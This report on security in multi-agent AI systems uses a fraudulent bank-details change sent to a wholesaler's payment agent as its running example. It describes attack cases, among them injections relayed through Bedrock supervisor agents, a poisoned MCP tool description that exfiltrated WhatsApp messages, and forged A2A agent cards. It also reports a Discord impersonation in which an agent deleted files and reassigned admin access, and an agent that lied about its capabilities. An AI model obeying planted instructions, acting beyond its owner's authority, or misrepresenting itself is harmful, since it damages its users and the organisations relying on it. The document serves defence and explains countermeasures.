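These rates apply to systems from early 2025 that included an agent able to run code, and the wholesaler's payment agent cannot run code. The same reasoning could still mislead the wholesaler's orchestrator. A false report that a transfer had failed would give the orchestrator a reason to look for other account details, and it might find them in the same message.

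### Tests on commercial products

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security team tested relayed attacks on Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build their own agents. The target was a sample application that Amazon publishes for training. Its supervisor agent receives the user's messages and delegates to three specialist agents, which forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. The attacker was a legitimate user of the chatbot, so the injections were direct, and the supervisor then passed them on.

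The researchers first worked out how the application distributed requests. Bedrock can send every request through the supervisor or add a router that forwards simple ones straight to a specialist. To learn about the specialists, the researchers then asked the supervisor a general question about what help was available. Its instructions forbade it to disclose its agents' names or tools, but its answer was detailed enough to reveal each specialist's role.

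With that information, the researchers addressed requests to a chosen specialist and told the supervisor to pass them on without paraphrasing. The solar panel agent had a tool meant for creating support tickets about technical faults it could not resolve. It used the tool to create a fraudulent ticket awarding the attacker a refund and credits, and the log contained the attacker's exact wording as the tool's input. In other tests, specialists described their own instructions and tools.

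Unit 42 had switched off two protections for these tests. One was Bedrock's guardrail, which filters inputs and outputs and includes a detector for prompt attacks. The other was an optional step that checks each request before any agent receives it. With the guardrail on, all the attacks failed, and Amazon's security team confirmed that both protections block them when properly configured. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself.

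This result is encouraging for filtering, but the test favoured the guardrail, which could examine the attacker's exact words before any agent rephrased them. A poisoned document that a specialist agent retrieved halfway through a task would have entered at a different point. Unit 42 also designed the attacks for an application without the guardrail, and an attacker who knew the guardrail was on would revise them.

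ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle internal requests, had a similar problem. In 2025, the security company AppOmni reported what it called second-order prompt injection in ServiceNow's agents. Text planted where a less protected agent would read it led that agent to enlist a more powerful one, which then did what the first could not. The attacker needed no access to the more powerful agent because default settings let agents find and recruit each other.

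### Trust between MCP servers

An attack can pass between tools in a similar way, since one agent often connects to several MCP servers run by different parties. One server can interfere with the others without communicating with them, because the agent reads all their tool descriptions in the same prompt.

Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in April 2025 with an agent connected to WhatsApp through a legitimate server. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the researchers added another server, presented as a source for a random fact of the day. After a while, that server changed its tool's description to include instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number through the legitimate server.

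The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval of new tools gave no protection. The WhatsApp server received a valid request from the right agent and had no way to detect that a hostile peer's description had prompted it. The peer was also harmless when the user connected it and changed later, so an owner would have to recheck descriptions whenever they change.

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, Syed (2026) explains that an agent's software trusts an MCP server to do only what its tools are supposed to do. The server, in turn, trusts that the details in a tool call come from an authorised agent that has vetted them. But anyone whose text the model reads may influence those details. Syed therefore recommends that servers treat every detail in a tool call as untrusted, and reports that some servers answer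 calls without checking who is making them.

Syed's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing. In it, Syed criticised the MCP specification in June 2026 for having no binding security requirements. The following month, the protocol's maintainers released a major revision that builds in OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision also shifts the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the developers and systems that use it. Kale, who builds agents that connect to companies' tools through MCP, warns that network security products cannot detect some of the resulting weaknesses. Better authorisation would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the agent was allowed to send messages.

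### The dispute over "protocol pivoting"

In October 2026, several news outlets reported research by Syed Anas Mohiuddin on attacks that combined these weaknesses. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, uses the term for attacks that enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between protocols to reach abilities available only through another. According to the preprint, each protocol's designers assumed that it would operate alone.

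In the sequence Syed's draft describes, an agent reads a planted instruction and uses an MCP tool to contact a service inside the company's network. It then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The preprint also describes an attack in the other direction, in which a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to MCP tools.

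The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* that Syed demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. A flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7 scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity, and the company fixed it in September. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, scored 8.

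The public record of the Google flaw is more limited. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, matches the press description but lists no discoverer. It describes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly. The toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted value in a request could send it to an internal service. Google has since restricted the addresses the toolbox may contact, according to iXBT.

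An attacker could exploit this flaw with a single agent or none. The score of 8 therefore measures the severity of the redirect flaw, not the danger of agents trusting one another. According to OSV, the assessment behind the score recorded no known exploitation. As of June, the scanner described in Syed's draft had found such flaws in test programs built to contain them, and he had left validation on working systems for later.

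Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins. Syed's sequence starts with an injected instruction, and every later step depends on a model obeying it. Protocol pivoting also closely resembles the hijacking that Triedman and colleagues described more than a year earlier. An owner has little reason to treat it as a new kind of threat that needs its own product.

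The term does point to something a defence against injection can miss. A company might filter everything that arrives from outside but let its own agents exchange messages freely. If a hostile message gets past the filter, nothing examines it again, and each agent that handles it makes it look more like the company's own business. By the last step of Syed's sequence, an outside company negotiating with the first agent could correctly confirm that agent's identity and still be dealing with a request that an attacker wrote.

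## How attackers pose as another agent or organisation

An attacker who cannot send a request through someone's genuine agent can pose as that agent instead. The false identity only has to pass the recipient's checks, and many recipients check very little. The easiest method is to copy a name. The method that takes the most work is to trick an employee into granting real access, after which every technical check passes because the access is genuine.

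### A borrowed name

When a program requests a web page, it sends a line of text called the user-agent header, which names the software making the request. The program can put any name there, so an attacker can pose as a well-known AI agent by copying that agent's header. A website that only checks the header against a list of allowed names will let the attacker in.

The names of AI agents have become more useful to attackers, and TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports an explanation from the security company Radware. Website owners used to assume that well-behaved bots only read pages. Agents that book hotels or buy tickets also have to submit forms, so a site that wants their business must let them, and an impostor using an agent's name gets the same permission. AI companies also use different methods to prove that traffic is theirs, and Radware expects attackers to copy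 whichever agent is easiest to imitate.

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots posing as a popular consumer AI agent. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The bots were trying stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk, an attack known as credential stuffing. Cequence, the security company that supplied the data, also counted visits from genuine agents across five industries that week. The bots made about one and a half times as many visits as all of those agents combined.

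The figure counts attempts, and Pogorelec doesn't mention any account that the attackers got into. Cequence sells protection against this kind of traffic and takes its data from the businesses it protects. Its numbers show that attackers use agents' names, but they don't measure how common the practice is across the web.

A later Cequence report covers bots that search websites for configuration files, keys and admin pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, Cequence blocked 37,917 such visits under AI agents' names between mid-May and mid-November. Daily visits rose from fewer than 30 in May to a peak of about 1,450 in October. Of the visits that claimed to come from Perplexity's agents, 63 per cent were searches for secrets. Any bot can use Perplexity's name, so this is not evidence against the company. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation*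 describes a single actor who posed as 32 different AI bots.

Genuine agents also sometimes hide what they are. Pogorelec describes automated traffic that appeared at a large telecoms company the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping baskets, but their headers were those of an ordinary desktop browser.

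A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The telecoms company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but about 98 per cent of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as would be expected if one operator had updated all its machines at once. Cequence's scoring rated more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

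Their behaviour exposed both groups, and Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do instead of the name they give. This is sensible for a website that can compare thousands of visits, but the wholesaler's purchasing agent may receive only one message about a bank account, which is too little to show a pattern.

### The owner's identity in a chat

An agent that takes orders through a chat service has to decide which messages come from its owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a test of this on Discord, where each account has a permanent user ID and a display name that its holder can change at any time. A stranger using a different name from the owner's first asked an agent to perform privileged operations. The agent refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The stranger then changed their display name to "Chris".

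When the stranger tried again in the same channel, the agent checked the user ID and detected the impersonation. The stranger then opened a new private channel under the same false name. This time the agent accepted the identity and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access.

The attacker needed only the owner's display name and a new channel. The agent had just checked a user ID, but in the new channel it apparently had nothing to compare the ID with and relied on the name. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's system instructions, so that it is available in every channel. The paper calls this a partial remedy. The model would still have to compare the IDs each time, and an attacker who took over the owner's account would have the right ID. The test is a single case study, so it does not establish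 how often agents make this mistake.

#### BodySnatcher

The same mistake can occur in ordinary software before any model is involved. In October 2025, AppOmni found a flaw in ServiceNow's platform that let an outsider impersonate any user whose email address they knew. AppOmni, which also reported second-order prompt injection in ServiceNow's agents, named it BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside programs so that employees can, for example, order hardware through Slack. A secret, similar to a password, is meant to identify the outside program, and a linking step is then meant to match the person with a ServiceNow account. AppOmni explains that when ServiceNow extended this arrangement to outside AI agents, it shipped the same secret to every customer. For these connections, the linking step also accepted an email address as proof of identity, without a password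 or second factor.

An attacker who obtained the shared secret could send messages as an administrator. The two checks confirmed that the secret was valid and that the email address belonged to a real account, but neither verified who was sending the message.

AppOmni considered this a fairly small risk on its own. An impostor could send a misleading request to support staff but would not receive their replies. The flaw became serious because the same entry point could start AI agents with the impersonated user's permissions, and ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records anywhere in the system. In AppOmni's demonstration, that agent created an administrator account that the attacker could log in to. The attacker did not need to override the agent's instructions, because the agent was carrying out what looked like an administrator's request.

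ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. On 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report, the company updated most of the systems it hosts. It also removed the example agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

### Agent cards and lookalike domains

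Under A2A, agents can learn what unfamiliar agents offer by reading their agent cards. An organisation publishes an agent card at a standard path on its web domain, so any client that knows the domain can find it. In version 1.0 of the protocol, a card has 14 fields, according to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026). Eight are compulsory: the agent's name, a description, the addresses where it accepts requests, a version number, its technical capabilities, the formats it accepts, the formats it returns and its skills. Each skill has its own description and can include sample requests. The optional fields include the organisation behind the agent, the ways to log in and a digital signature.

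An orchestrator that needs another agent's help starts with the addresses of one or more candidates, which may come from a registry, its own settings or the user. It fetches each agent's card and puts the card's descriptive text in its model's prompt. The model compares the descriptions with the task and chooses an agent, and no person reviews the choice. The orchestrator then sends the task to the address given in the chosen agent's card.

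The card therefore affects the orchestrator's model before the other agent has done any work. A provider can exaggerate its agent's accuracy to win the task, advertise a skill that does something else, or plant instructions in a description. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that the A2A specification gives no guidance on whether to trust a card beyond checking its format.

Habler and colleagues described the simplest forgery in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), the same month Google announced A2A. The attacker publishes a forged agent card on a malicious domain and receives tasks meant for the genuine agent, along with any data in them. The attacker needs little more than a cheap domain with a name close to the real one and a copy of the genuine card, which is often public.

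The orchestrator may check that the card has the right format and that its connection to the domain is secure, but a careful forgery passes both checks. Web encryption confirms that the orchestrator has reached the domain it asked for, not that the domain belongs to the supplier. A signature could tie the card to its publisher, but A2A does not require one.

#### Choosing between genuine and forged cards

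In *A2ASecBench*, a benchmark presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick out an agent's genuine card. They used a language model to invent agents and write their cards, then made about ten altered copies of each card. Each copy changed one detail, such as the name, web address, version number or a stated capability. The attack succeeded if the model failed to choose the original.

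The team ran 100 such tests in each of travel, healthcare and finance. The attack success rate, averaged over five models from 2024 and 2025, was between 82 and 83 per cent in each field. The models were Grok 4, which did best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

These rates are less alarming than they look, because nearly all the cards were fakes and a model choosing at random would fail about 90 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also varied the number of copies. The last column below gives the failure rate for random choice.

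| Altered copies beside the genuine card | Attack success rate | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (main test, average of five models) | 82–83% | about 90% |

Li and colleagues interpret the rise from three copies to seven as a sign that a few more forgeries can defeat the selection process, but most of that rise would occur even if the model were guessing. The results therefore show that the models could barely tell the cards apart, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on a model to do so.

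The orchestrators probably could not have done much better. If two cards differ only in their version number, nothing in either one shows which the real provider wrote. The researchers also wrote a more cautious prompt that told the model to reject cards without a valid signature, but the card template had no signature field. An orchestrator needs information from outside the card, such as an address that the wholesaler saved when it first dealt with the supplier. A wholesaler that always used that address would not face this choice, so the test mainly concerns orchestrators that look for new partners in an open registry.

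#### False claims about capabilities

A card can also misstate what an agent does even when it comes from the organisation it names. Li and colleagues call this capability cloaking. They placed one such agent among honest ones in a system built from the A2A project's official sample code. Its card listed ordinary functions, but they had set up the agent to behave differently. They counted the attack as successful if the rest of the system did not detect the mismatch.

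The attack succeeded every time in all three fields. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance and from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, where the loss was nearly a third. The researchers had instructed the dishonest agent to invent its answers, inflate every number and add a banner stating that all the data was fabricated, so a person reading the answers would have noticed at once.

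The perfect success rate reflects the sample code more than the difficulty of detection. The researchers' recommendations imply that the system had no component that compared an agent's behaviour with its card, so it was unlikely to detect a mismatch. The fall in scores is better evidence of the harm, since it shows that one dishonest agent can spoil the work the user receives from the whole group.

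The Agent Network Protocol, a different standard from A2A with a similar kind of card, has the same weakness. Spoofing succeeded 98 per cent of the time on it, and cloaking again succeeded every time.

An agent that gains acceptance through a false card can then attack the user directly. In another of the benchmark's tests, a malicious agent was asked for a document and returned one with a hidden script meant to run in the user's browser. The orchestrator delivered the document every time, and still did so between 91 and 94 per cent of the time with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter, in place. The researchers counted delivery as a successful attack, so a browser with good protections might still have blocked the script.

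### Real access obtained by deceit

An attacker who persuades a person to approve a hostile agent doesn't need to forge anything technical. Proofpoint, a security company, demonstrated this technique, called BluePhishing, against Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities within a company's Microsoft services. ilSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* makes clear that Proofpoint's research describes a proof of concept, not an observed campaign, although the headline of Fadilpašić's November report, *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents* (2026), suggests that criminals already use the technique.

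Microsoft's Entra Agent ID creates agents from blueprints, which are templates that set an agent's configuration, credentials and permissions. An attacker prepares a blueprint in their own Microsoft environment and sends an employee or administrator at the target company a link to a genuine Microsoft page for approving it. If the victim accepts, Microsoft's system registers the blueprint inside the company and gives it permission to create agent identities there.

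The attacker still holds the credentials for the original blueprint and can use them to create up to 250 of these agents per blueprint. The new agents can inherit the blueprint's permissions and use them to reach the company's data.

Common advice on phishing is of little use here because the page's address really belongs to Microsoft and the attacker does not need an employee's password. Microsoft's system can confirm that someone with the necessary authority approved the blueprint, but not that this person understood who had made it.

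The company may also struggle to see what it has approved. In Proofpoint's tests, some inherited permissions were visible only in the access tokens that the agents used while running, not in Entra's management portal.

Criminals already use a similar trick to get into people's accounts. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Huntress discovered. The attackers exploit a sign-in method meant for devices such as smart TVs and printers, which cannot easily handle a password prompt. The attacker generates a code and sends it to the victim on the pretext that there is a confidentiality agreement to read. The victim enters the code on a real Microsoft page and signs in, which gives the attacker access to the account.

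In November, the attackers used this access to register 468 of their own devices at 305 organisations. Registration gave them a credential that kept working after the victim changed their password, so the organisation also had to delete the device. Microsoft's security product raised an incident for only 25 of 47 victims at organisations where Huntress could see its alerts.

The campaign shows that many people will complete an approval on a genuine page for someone they have never met. It did not involve AI agents, so it is not evidence that BluePhishing would work equally well. At a company that adds new agents every week, though, an unfamiliar agent asking for access might look even less suspicious than a stranger would.

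### Who might have sent the new bank details

In the message about new bank details, the supplier's identity could be false in several ways, and each would look different to the wholesaler.

| What is false | What the attacker needs | What the wholesaler would find |
|---|---|---|
| The name on the message | The supplier's name | A familiar name, sent from an unfamiliar account |
| The person or agent in a chat | The display name of the supplier's usual contact, and a new channel | The right display name, but a different user ID |
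| The link between the message and the supplier's account | The supplier's email address and a flaw like BodySnatcher | A message that its own software attributes to the supplier |
| The agent card and its domain | A similar domain and a copy of the supplier's card | A well-formed card and a secure connection to the wrong domain |
| The reason for granting access | An employee who approves a hostile agent as the supplier's | A registered agent with permissions that the wholesaler granted |

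The wholesaler could catch the first two methods by comparing the account or user ID with one it had saved earlier, and the lookalike domain by comparing it with a saved domain. The other two are harder to detect from the message itself, because the wholesaler's own systems would identify the sender as genuine.

The message could also come from the supplier's real agent after an attacker has compromised it. The attacker may have stolen the agent's credentials, or the agent may have followed an instruction that somebody planted in its incoming mail. The name, account, domain and card would all be correct. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a compromised provider more dangerous than an invented one, because it exploits any trust the provider has earned, including a place on a list of approved partners.

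One compromise can also affect many customers. A supplier that offers agents through Entra may use a single blueprint for all its customers. Datadog Security Labs warns in *Entra Agent ID* (2026) that anyone who can add a credential to that blueprint can access every agent identity made from it, including those inside other organisations. In a scenario it worked through, an attacker took over an administrator's account at a parent company and targeted a subsidiary through a blueprint the two companies shared.

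Attackers have used the same advantage with ordinary email. ITPro's *Microsoft warns of rising AitM phishing attacks on energy sector* describes a campaign that began with messages from the compromised address of an organisation the recipients trusted. After taking over a recipient's account, the attackers used it to send more than 600 emails to that person's contacts. When some of those contacts wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, the attackers replied from the compromised account and then deleted the exchange so that the account's owner would not see it. An attacker could likewise confirm the message about the bank account if the wholesaler's agent replied to ask whether the supplier had sent it.

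## Checking who sent a message

A reply from the sender's own account proves little, so the wholesaler needs evidence that its software can verify independently. That evidence can concern authentication (which party sent the message), authorisation (whether the recipient allows that party to do what the message asks) or delegation (whether the person or company behind an agent gave it the power it is using). A supplier's agent might be genuine and have the wholesaler's permission to update payment details, even though nobody at the supplier told it to change banks.

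The wholesaler's software could check the message about the new bank account in five steps, looking at the domain the sender claims, the agent card published there, the message's signature, the access token that came with it, and any proof that the supplier approved this particular change.

### The connection and the domain

When a program connects to a server over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, the server presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a public key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers and other software trust for this purpose, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The server then proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on keys to encrypt the rest of the exchange. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encryption in production systems and advises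 clients to verify the server's certificate.

Normally only the server proves its identity in this way. The supplier's agent learns that it has reached the wholesaler, but the wholesaler learns nothing about the agent that called. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, proposed a form of this for bots in May 2025, along with signatures on individual requests. The signatures have gained far more support than mutual TLS, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

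Without mutual TLS, the wholesaler's software has to open its own connection to the domain named in the message and fetch the card and keys published there. A valid certificate shows that the software has reached a server run by whoever controls that domain. A lookalike domain can have a valid certificate too, so the software has to compare the domain with the one the wholesaler saved earlier.

### A signed agent card

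A digital signature is a value computed from a piece of data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and the check fails if a single character of the data has changed.

Version 1.0 of A2A uses the JSON Web Signature format to sign cards. The publisher first removes the card's signature field and any default values that the protocol leaves out, then rewrites the rest in a standard form, with fixed ordering and spacing. Without this step, two programs could write the same card slightly differently, and a valid signature would fail the check. The publisher signs the result together with a short header that names the signing method and the key. The recipient prepares the card in the same way, obtains the public key and verifies the signature.

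*Card signing*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2, explains that HTTPS authenticates only the connection, whereas a card's signature stays with the card when someone stores it or passes it on through a registry. If an attacker copies a supplier's card and changes only the address where tasks are sent, the supplier's signature no longer matches.

But the card's header may also give the location of the public key. An attacker with a lookalike domain can sign a forged card with a new key, point to that key in the header, and pass the check. The recipient then knows only that the card's author controls the key. To confirm that the card came from the supplier, the recipient needs a key that it already associates with the supplier, and the specification allows clients to keep a store of such keys. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), therefore treats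 the signature as protection for the card's integrity, and trusting the organisation behind the key as a separate decision.

A signature also doesn't make a card's claims true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a card on the public web with an instruction for other agents to make its product their top recommendation for cryptocurrency analysis. A valid signature on that card would only confirm that its publisher meant to write the instruction. Checking the card also doesn't show whether the supplier's agent sent the message about the bank account, since an impostor can refer to the supplier's real card.

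### A signed request

A signature on the message itself can close that gap. HTTP Message Signatures is a general standard for signing web requests, and Web Bot Auth is a proposal to use it for bots and agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the proposal in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In the usual arrangement it works as follows:

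1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a standard address on its domain.
2. For each request, the agent selects the parts to sign. They must include the server it is contacting and the web address that leads to its public key. The agent adds a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The agent signs this material and sends the signature, the list of signed parts and the key's location in three headers.
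4. The recipient fetches the published keys, or uses a saved copy, selects the one that matches the fingerprint and verifies the signature.

A valid result proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the recipient has authorised the request. Their first aim is to let a website check that it is dealing with the same party as before. The operator can replace its keys and still be recognised, because the recipient identifies it by the address and not the individual key. This suits the wholesaler, which mostly wants to know whether the message comes from the supplier it has dealt with for years.

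However, the minimum signature doesn't protect payment details, because it covers the destination server but not the body of the request, where the account number would be. Anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse its signature with a different body on the same server until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. To protect the account number, the supplier's agent has to add a digest, a short value computed from the body, and sign that too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body worth protecting. A wholesaler that accepts bank details this way should require the digest, and can also ask for a nonce, a value meant for one use, so that its software can recognise a repeated request.

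Recipients can also attribute a request to the wrong sender by mistake. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at one address and then signs a request that lists the supplier's address as the sender's. Software that looks up keys by fingerprint alone will find the attacker's key in its saved copies, accept the signature and attribute the request to the supplier. The supplier cannot prevent this, because the software never consults the supplier's address. Meunier and Major therefore require recipients to look up the address and the key together. They also warn that an attacker chooses the address that the recipient fetches, which creates the same risk of server-side request forgery as the flaw in Google's database toolbox. Their precautions include refusing redirects and blocking addresses inside the recipient's network.

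The proposal has no way to revoke a supplier's stolen private key. The supplier can remove the public key from its site, but recipients may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire. The draft's sample settings let them keep a copy for 24 hours. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that acts faster, although a thief with the private key can keep making new signatures.

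### A token with a stated scope

So far the wholesaler has only authenticated the sender. For authorisation, many systems use access tokens, which a server issues to a client for use in later requests. OAuth lets the issuer limit each token to a scope, a stated set of permissions. The wholesaler could give the supplier's agent a token that lets it submit invoices and ask about orders, but not change payment details.

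Under A2A, the wholesaler's agent card lists the kinds of credential its agent accepts. The supplier obtains a token through a separate process, and its agent attaches the token to every request. The wholesaler's server must check the token each time and decide whether to allow the action. A2A leaves the rules for that decision to the operator, who can base them on the skill requested, the data involved and the token's scope. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that A2A makes authentication optional, so an agent's card need not list any credentials.

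A valid token proves that the issuer granted certain permissions. Anyone who copies an ordinary bearer token can use it, so the token doesn't prove who is presenting it.

The scope also limits only the operations that the wholesaler's software can tell apart. If changing a bank account is a separate operation, the software can refuse a token that lacks permission for it. But if the supplier's token only covers sending messages, a notice of new bank details is permitted like any other message, and the purchasing agent's model may put the new account number into a payment without any check on whether the supplier's agent was allowed to change it.

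Other identifiers can become credentials by accident. Ghumare says that knowing a task's ID should not be enough to read the task. An agent should also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see, since different answers would let an outsider learn which tasks exist.

### Proof that someone delegated the action

The token records what the wholesaler allows the supplier's agent to do. It doesn't show that anyone at the supplier wanted this change.

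A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs permission. The agent explains what it needs, and the client can approve, negotiate or refuse the request, or pass it to its own client, and so on until it reaches a person if necessary. According to Ghumare, the pause itself grants nothing, and an agent must not assume that a credential it receives for one request also covers later messages in the same task. Credentials should go straight to the agent that asked for them, because any agent that relayed them could read them. If they have to pass through other agents, the specification recommends binding them to the requesting agent so that no other agent can use them.

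These rules help an agent obtain permission, but an outside recipient also needs a way to verify that permission. *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF with no official standing, describes one agent starting a second, which then contacts an outside service. No current standard lets that service verify that the first agent legitimately started the second, or that the second has no wider permissions than it should.

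Payments have more developed schemes. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists Google's AP2 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as commerce protocols, and describes such schemes as complements to cards and registries. In the design Google published in 2025, AP2 uses signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the basket, and then the customer signs the same details. A customer who will be absent signs limits in advance, such as what the agent may buy and the highest price. The parties handling the payment can then compare the purchase with what the customer signed.

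Visa's protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a merchant and marks whether it is browsing or paying. The merchant verifies the signature with a key from Visa's directory, and the request can also carry details that help the merchant recognise the customer. The signature shows that an approved agent sent the request. An AP2 mandate goes further by showing that someone with the customer's key agreed to a purchase or a set of limits, but neither proves that the customer understood what the agent was doing.

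Both schemes mainly help a seller confirm that an agent's order is genuine, but the wholesaler is the buyer. A mandate from its manager could show that she approved a payment to the supplier, but not that the account number belongs to the supplier. To confirm the account number, the wholesaler would need an authorised person at the supplier to sign the new account details. The two companies would have to agree in advance who may sign and with which key.

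### Four senders who ask for the same change

Suppose the wholesaler has set up all five checks and saved the supplier's domain. The same notice of new bank details could come from four kinds of sender.

| Check | False name, no key | Lookalike domain with its own key | Stolen signing key | Genuine agent relaying planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain matches the saved one | Passes if the sender names the real domain | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
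| Card has a valid signature | Passes, because the real card is genuine | Passes, unless the wholesaler saved the supplier's key | Passes | Passes |
| Request has a valid signature | Stopped | Passes | Passes until recipients stop accepting the key | Passes |
| Token allows the change | Stopped | Stopped, unless the wholesaler gives tokens to anyone | Stopped if the thief has no token | Passes |
| Supplier approved the change | Stopped | Stopped if the wholesaler knows who may approve | Stopped if approvals need a different key | Passes if the agent may approve changes itself |

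Every signature from the lookalike domain is mathematically valid, so software that checks only whether a signature verifies will accept them all. The wholesaler can detect the forgery by comparing the domain with the one it has on record for the supplier.

The later checks help against a thief only if they use separate secrets. If a supplier keeps its signing key, token and approval key on the same server, a thief may steal all three in one break-in.

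In the last case, the supplier's agent has read an email in which an attacker planted a false announcement that the company has changed banks. The agent believes it and notifies customers. The agent's message comes from the right domain, and the agent's card is intact. The agent signs the request with the supplier's key and includes a digest of the body, so nobody can alter the account number on the way. Its token allows it to update payment details, and the supplier has given it standing authority to send such updates. The wholesaler's software runs all five checks correctly and accepts the attacker's account number.

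The checks fail here because a signature identifies the agent that sent the text, but not where that agent got it. The signature also protects the attacker's account number from alteration. The supplier could require a person to approve every change of bank details, which would give it a real chance of catching this message, provided that the person reads the account number and knows it is wrong. If the person approves whatever the agent presents, the message will still have a valid signature.

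Proof of identity is still useful because it excludes the many attackers who have neither a key nor access to the supplier's agent, and because the wholesaler then knows which company to contact when something goes wrong.

### How far the standards have got

Few suppliers could pass all five checks in late 2026. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for agent cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. Their search would have missed cards that companies share privately, and probably many on subdomains, so A2A may be more common between established partners than on the open web. Most of the files that companies publish as agent cards do not follow the A2A standard, according to Lane's *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), which draws on the experience of building a public directory of cards.

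Ghumare reports that A2A's Python and JavaScript toolkits can sign and verify cards, although the JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification was settled. He advises developers who can make only one security improvement this quarter to start verifying signatures, because an unverified card amounts to a URL chosen by a stranger.

Web Bot Auth is in use but unfinished, and most web requests still carry no signature. Meunier and Major mention that some deployed agents still send an older version of one header, so operators adopted the proposal before its details were settled. An IETF working group issued the text as its own draft in September 2026. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group's specifications had been due for the next stage of approval by the end of April.

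The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to adapt existing identity and access management systems for AI agents. They ask industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The centre usually produces reference designs, which show how to combine products that companies can already buy.

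The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The centre has published a summary of them and now takes comments continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The responses have not yet produced a standard that the wholesaler can require its suppliers to meet.

### Messages without a signature

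Since most senders don't sign, the wholesaler cannot treat the lack of a signature as a sign of attack. Meunier and Major argue that a missing signature tells a recipient nothing, not even whether the sender is a person or a machine. Being unable to reach the sender's published keys isn't a sign of attack either, since the sender's site may just be down. In either case, the software should not assume the message came from the supplier just because it contains the supplier's name. It can refuse the request and ask for a signature, which the draft provides for, or accept the message as one from an unknown sender.

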